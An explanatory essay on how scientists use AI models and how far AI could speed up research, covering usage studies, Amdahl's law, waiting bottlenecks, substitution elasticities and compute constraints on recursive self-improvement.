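The largest record of AI use in science is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Software sorted the sessions by field and task without keeping their content. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* lists each kind of task's share of sessions beside the share of time researchers spend on it.

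| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% | Not given |
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The shares of time spent collecting and analysing data are close to the 24 and 26 percent that neuroscientists reported in the survey described earlier. Relative to the time each task takes, scientists use Claude five times as much for writing as for collecting data.

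A share of sessions doesn't measure how much work AI does in total. If every scientist used Claude twice as much for everything, the percentages would stay the same. A session that polishes a cover letter also counts as much as one that analyses a year of measurements. The table shows where AI use is concentrated, but it cannot show what share of the analysis or writing AI does.

Researchers' use of AI roughly follows what it can do. Anthropic had a language model score how well AI could in theory perform each task. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, tasks in the top fifth got two to four times as much AI use as the time spent on them would suggest. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none.

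Generating ideas is an exception, because it accounts for few sessions even though it requires no physical work. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly in the life and health sciences and all active users of AI. They named generating ideas and collecting data as the most important parts of research, and used AI relatively little for both. They may not trust AI with ideas, or they may enjoy that part of the job too much to delegate it. Ideas can also come out of sessions that the software labelled as data analysis.

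Use varies even more between fields. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of the research sessions on Claude Code. AI and machine learning researchers are 1.2 percent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 percent of the sessions. AI use at AI companies is therefore a poor guide to its use in a chemistry department. The sample covers only personal accounts, so it leaves out scientists who use only accounts bought by their university or company.

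OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar concentration in more than half a million messages from a smaller group, 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Over half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing. Scientists often asked the model to propose a direction when they were looking for one, but once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or criticise it.

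The messages also give some idea of how much scientists check AI's answers. They followed up on about a third of requests, asking the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The other two-thirds may also have involved human work that the messages don't show. A scientist may give up on a poor answer and do the task herself, or spend an hour checking a good one against the original papers.

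In Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, two researchers describe using Anthropic's tool for scientists, to which the company gave them early access. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer, said that its suggestions for the next analysis often included the top three he had in mind. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used it to produce literature reviews much faster than people could write them, but had to check them carefully for mistakes. The tool also couldn't open papers behind paywalls.

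Few social scientists used coding agents when Anthropic surveyed them for a study published in May 2026, although their research, like programming, is mostly done at a desk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*, 39 percent of economists used coding agents, compared with 4 percent of education researchers. Of those who used agents, 97 percent generated code for data analysis. PhD students and postdocs used agents far more than professors, who do less of the analysis themselves.

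### At the bench

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI's advice helps people at the bench. Some had access to language models from mid-2025. Those with and without the models did not differ significantly on the main measure of laboratory success.

The trial is the best available evidence on this point, but its scope is narrow. With 153 people, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Newer models may give better advice, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a novice because she can tell which suggestions are sensible.

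### Hours saved

We lack a survey of how many hours scientists save with AI and what they do with that time. The closest large survey covers workers in general. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies, who said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8 to 12 percent of an eight-hour day. The respondents had chosen to use OpenAI's product and knew they were answering its maker.

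How scientists use the hours AI saves matters as much as how many it saves. A postdoc who saves five hours on analysis could run another experiment, write another grant proposal or go home. The FDP asked professors how they used the time they saved when grant rules loosened in the 1990s, but nobody seems to have asked on a comparable scale about time saved by AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an economics PhD student at MIT, appeared to show how an AI tool changed scientists' work in the materials laboratory of a large company. It reported that the tool took over much of the work of thinking up new materials, and that scientists moved their time to judging the candidates the tool proposed. Prominent economists praised the paper, and it spread quickly because it reported how scientists spent their time before and after they got the tool,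 which other studies had not done.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public server where the student had posted it. Its figures can't be used as evidence, although articles published before the announcement still repeat them. The shift it described could still be real. Scientists do ask ChatGPT to propose research directions, but their messages don't show how long they then spend judging the proposals.

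## How much faster research would go

A scientist who saves five hours on data analysis by using AI may still have to wait three weeks for her cells to grow. How much sooner she gets a result depends on how much of the project AI speeds up and how long the rest takes.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share f of it s times as fast. That share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up S, which is Amdahl's law as a formula:

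S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 60 percent of a project 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its original time, so it goes about 2.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than 2.5 times, because the other 40 percent takes as long as before. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − f).

Once AI is fast, widening the range of work it can do helps more than making it faster still. Increasing s, the speedup on the work AI can do, from 100 to 1,000 raises the overall speedup S only from 2.46 to 2.50. Keeping s at 100 and increasing f, the share of work AI can do, from 0.6 to 0.8 raises S to 4.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both kinds of progress in an economic model of AI research. As technology improves in the model, each unit of computing power supplies more AI research,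 which roughly corresponds to a higher s. The share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks, which corresponds to a higher f.

### Hours and days

To estimate how much sooner a result arrives, f has to be a share of elapsed time. The absorbable fraction is a share of research hours, so using it as f gives a ceiling on how much work a laboratory's staff can get through. For the biology laboratory in the earlier estimate, the absorbable fraction was 27 to 67 percent, which would give ceilings of 1.4 to 3 times the current amount of work.

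Take an experimental cycle that lasts 50 days, and a researcher who works on nothing else.

| Stage | Days now | Days if AI does the thinking instantly |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 0 |
| Hands-on work | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | 30 | 30 |
| Analysis | 10 | 0 |
| Elapsed time | 50 | 35 |
| Days of labour | 20 | 5 |

Design and analysis are cognitive work, and they take up 15 of the 20 days of labour, or 75 percent. Using 0.75 as f gives a maximum speedup of 4 times. But design and analysis take up only 30 percent of the 50 days, which gives a maximum speedup of about 1.4 times.

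The higher figure applies when projects overlap. A researcher who fills every waiting day with other projects completes 2.5 cycles in 50 days of labour. If each cycle needed only five days of her time, she could complete ten, four times as many. She would have to keep seven experiments going at once, with enough incubators and instruments for all of them. Each result would still take 35 days, so someone waiting for a particular one would get it only 1.4 times as fast. Most laboratories already overlap their projects to some degree, so they would probably gain more in output than in speed.

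### What researchers wait for

The 30 days of waiting are an assumption, and the evidence on real waits comes mostly from scientists' descriptions, not measurements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing cells or running a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, often with no obvious way to speed it up. Animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years.

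The limit on how much faster research could go depends heavily on the length of the wait. The examples below all involve 15 days of thinking, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Experiment | Hands-on days | Waiting days | Ceiling on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computer run | 0 | 1 | 16 times |
| Ten-day AI training run | 0 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Cell culture | 5 | 30 | 1.4 times |
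| Six-month mouse experiment | 5 | 180 | 1.1 times |

Other waits come from shared equipment and from other people's decisions. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman describes waiting lists at shared facilities, queues for DNA sequencing and late reagent deliveries. He also says that ethics, animal and biosafety approvals and data-sharing agreements all take many months, and that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. An ethics application that takes ten hours to write may then spend three months with a committee.

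Approvals and grants usually delay a project once, not in every cycle as cell growth does. Suppose a grant takes 15 months, or 456 days, and the project then needs ten cycles of 50 days, for a total of 956 days. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the total would fall to 806 days, a speed-up of 1.2 times. If the funder decided in four weeks, as Blekhman would like, the total would fall to 528 days without any AI, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both changes together would give a speed-up of 2.5 times.

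This example overstates the damage from slow funding, because most laboratories use earlier grants to work on something else while a proposal is under review. Slow funding delays the proposed work, but may not reduce the laboratory's total output by much.

### Why AI may not speed up science yet

Blekhman argues that physical, institutional and human delays set the pace of biomedical research, and that AI currently shortens almost none of them. In his example, reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's timeline, so doing both 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

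The arithmetic is right, but the 5 percent leaves out data analysis, which Blekhman also says AI does. Although he writes that analysing a dataset ten times as fast moves a project forward only marginally, it would save nine days, or 18 percent, in the 50-day cycle above. That is far less than the acceleration AI companies predict, but enough for a laboratory to notice.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. He counts only drug design as AI among the platform's six parts, although another is machine learning infrastructure. The rest make the molecules, check their quality and test them in cells and mice. Capable built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory.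 The example also weakens his case a little by suggesting that a company with enough money can remove much of the waiting that other laboratories accept.

Blekhman compares AI with computers in the 1980s. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, after organisations had changed how they worked. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, after a similar or possibly longer delay. He wants funders to shorten grant cycles and universities to speed up their reviews.

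Google DeepMind, which develops AI systems for scientists, takes a similar view in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers. The paper argues that AI agents make it easy to generate many hypotheses, while testing them remains slow and expensive in most fields. Scientists already struggle to get time in shared facilities, and the company expects the shortage to grow.

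A simple model of a queue shows how AI could make these waits longer. If requests for a machine arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

ρ/(1 − ρ)

times the average length of a booking, where ρ is the share of time the machine is in use. At 80 percent use, the wait is four bookings long. If AI leads scientists to request 15 percent more time, use rises to 92 percent and the wait to 11.5 bookings. With half-day bookings, the wait grows from two days to almost six. In the 50-day cycle, those extra days would cancel about a quarter of the time saved on thinking.

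Google DeepMind recommends public investment in test facilities and automated laboratories. It makes tools that generate hypotheses, so it would benefit from both. The company does not expect automation to solve the whole problem, because even an automated laboratory cannot make cells grow faster.

### Choosing better experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same steps with AI as without it. But AI might also reduce the number of experiments needed. If a project takes n cycles of c days each, its length is nc, and the overall speed-up is

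S = (n<sub>old</sub>/n<sub>new</sub>) × (c<sub>old</sub>/c<sub>new</sub>).

Shortening the 50-day cycle to 35 days makes the project go 1.43 times as fast. If better choices also halve the number of cycles, it goes 2.9 times as fast, even though the waiting and hands-on work in each cycle take as long as before.

Some evidence suggests that AI can make better choices about which drugs to test. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped.

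Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five work, there is a 30 percent chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks by luck alone. Google DeepMind also chose which case to publicise, and calls it a positive example.

In another case, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it proposed five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Having that explanation earlier could have saved the team years of following other leads. They would still have had to test it, and nobody can say how many of the other explanations they would also have tested if they had not known the answer.

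A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggested that laboratories could check whether such rankings work by testing a few of the AI's lower-ranked suggestions alongside its top-ranked ones and comparing the success rates. The reader also pointed out that practical constraints change experiments before they start. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed testing treatments for an eye disease on cells taken directly from the retina, but the researchers used a standard cell line because it was available and quicker.

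### Running experiments in parallel

Scientists can also save time by running experiments side by side. Suppose exactly one of eight compounds works and AI does all the thinking. Testing them one at a time takes an average of 4.5 cycles of 35 days, or about 158 days. If eight people test one compound each, they have the answer in 35 days, but they run eight experiments instead of an average of 4.5.

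A researcher working alone would need 40 days for the hands-on work. The last experiment would then need a 30-day wait, so she would have every result on day 70. Without AI, designing and analysing eight separate experiments would add 120 days of thinking, and she could hardly attempt this. So AI can make parallel experiments practical even where it does none of the bench work, but the gain then depends on how many people and machines are available.

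Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the last. Amodei calls this serial dependence, and it is one reason he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of biological progress in a single year. He argues that each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and that scientists have to run some minimum number of them in sequence to learn what they can't work out by reasoning alone. But he thinks many of the most important discoveries are independent of each other, so many groups of AI systems could pursue them at once.

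### Simulation and new methods

In mathematics and much of computer science, a computer can do both the thinking and the testing. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software then checks every step. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, generates thousands of algorithms, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. Its results for new materials, however, are only suggestions until someone makes the materials and measures them.

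If a one-day simulation could replace the physical part of half the cycles in the example above, the average cycle would fall to 18 days, and research would go 2.8 times as fast as now. This only works if the simulation is accurate. When it wrongly rules out a promising compound, nobody runs the experiment that would have revealed the mistake.

Even in mathematics, human review can limit the pace of research. In a February 2026 challenge, mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six within a week. Thang Luong, who leads the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

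Amodei's most ambitious argument is that AI could replace slow methods with faster ones. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs people and robots and invents new techniques, rather than as a tool for analysing data. In his view, about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks millions of copies of an AI that surpasses Nobel laureates could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

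Instant thinking would speed up the 50-day cycle 1.43 times, so reaching ten times would require another factor of seven from fewer cycles, parallel work and new methods combined. Amodei uses history to argue for gains of this size. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR sequences in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. He infers that cleverer researchers would have done it sooner. However, biologists spent some of those years finding out what the sequences did, which took experiments as well as insight.

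Amodei's point about clinical trials is more convincing. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the difference the drug makes, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. If a hospital network enrols 20 patients a week, a trial of 800 takes 40 weeks to fill and a trial of 200 takes ten. Better ideas for drugs can therefore shorten enrolment, although doctors still have to follow patients long enough to see the benefit and any harm.

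Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubted that anyone could confidently rule out much smarter AI finding ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he described. This objection is hard to refute because nobody can list the methods such a system might invent, but it doesn't help estimate how much faster research would go.

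### Thinking and experiment as substitutes or complements

Economists express these disagreements with a few parameters. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. The share and productivity correspond to f and s in Amdahl's law. The strength of bottlenecks depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another.

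The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let E be the capacity to run experiments, L the amount of cognitive labour and γ the weight of experiments, between 0 and 1. Research effort is then

R = (γE<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is above 1, thinking and experiment are substitutes, so a group with few experiments can compensate by thinking harder. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking soon stops helping. At exactly 1, the formula becomes E<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

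The table shows what happens if cognitive labour becomes abundant while experimental capacity stays the same, with equal weights on both.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |

At σ = 0.5, starting from E = L = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law with f = 1 − γ and s = L. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to research therefore assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for experiment. Claiming that AI will choose better experiments amounts to claiming that σ is higher than 0.5.

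Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the ceiling for the whole economy. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

They call the remaining tasks "weak links", because every task is essential and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. If cognitive tasks account for a third of the economy, automating them raises output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 20 percent at 0.3, the value they use in their main simulations. Automating tasks that make up 95 percent of costs multiplies output by 20 at σ = 0.5 but by only 3.6 at 0.3. So most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to research. Computers can calculate at great speed, but people still have to decide which hypothesis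 to test.

The blogger Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that this model assumes a fixed set of tasks, and expects much faster growth because AI will be more general. Jones and Tonetti do allow new ways of doing an old task, as when farmers moved from oxen to tractors. Much then depends on how broadly someone defines a task. AI cannot breed mice without hands, but if the task is defined as finding out whether a drug is toxic, AI might help to design a test on cells that makes the mice unnecessary.

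Other models assume σ = 1, which puts no ceiling on the gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American R&D spending. With this weight, 100 times the thinking yields 25 times the research effort. But some labour spending pays for bench work. If a quarter of it does, the weight falls to about 0.53 and the gain to 11 times.

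In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model the productivity of science as the product of productivity in four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing. They stress that a bottleneck in any stage can lower overall productivity. But in their equation, making one stage ten times as productive makes science as a whole ten times as productive, however slow testing is. The equation therefore implies larger gains from partial automation than their warnings about bottlenecks suggest.

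Bertolotti and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of professors' output. It is a reasonable approximation when a professor gains or loses a few hours a week. But it implies that a professor with a tiny budget and unlimited time could produce unlimited science, so it is unreliable when thinking becomes 100 times as plentiful.

### Computing power as the laboratory bench

AI research is the one field where economists have tried to measure σ between thinking and experiment. There, E is computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of the models it released.

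Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether more thinking can replace experiments. It might, because researchers can design experiments carefully and try ideas at small scale, but they eventually have to test ideas in large, expensive training runs. To find out which effect is stronger, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024 for the oldest of the four. If compute and staff are good substitutes, companies should shift strongly towards compute as it becomes cheaper relative to wages.

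The simpler model gives σ = 2.58, which means thinking and compute are easy to substitute for each other. The alternative model counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. Because those models have grown so quickly, each experiment has become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

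The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate depends mostly on how staff numbers moved with prices. The one-third ratio, which they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, also conflicts with the 90 percent figure, which implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. The two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the years could.

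If thinking and compute are complements, a company that gained a million AI researchers but no more chips would soon run out of useful work for them. Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI could then set off rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in software only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They consider this implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off the same process without AI. If thinking and compute are substitutes, such a process is possible but not certain.

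Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They instead estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself, without more staff or chips, if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents launched, based on how much faster AI company staff say they work. Such reports tend to be too high, so the real figure is probably even further below 15 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

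They also describe how AI research could speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can reduce the computation needed for only one. As that process shrinks, the other accounts for nearly all the computation, so further improvements barely reduce the total. This is Amdahl's law again, with computation in place of time. Improvements can also reach a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

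A chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how AI companies divide their R&D compute between the two.
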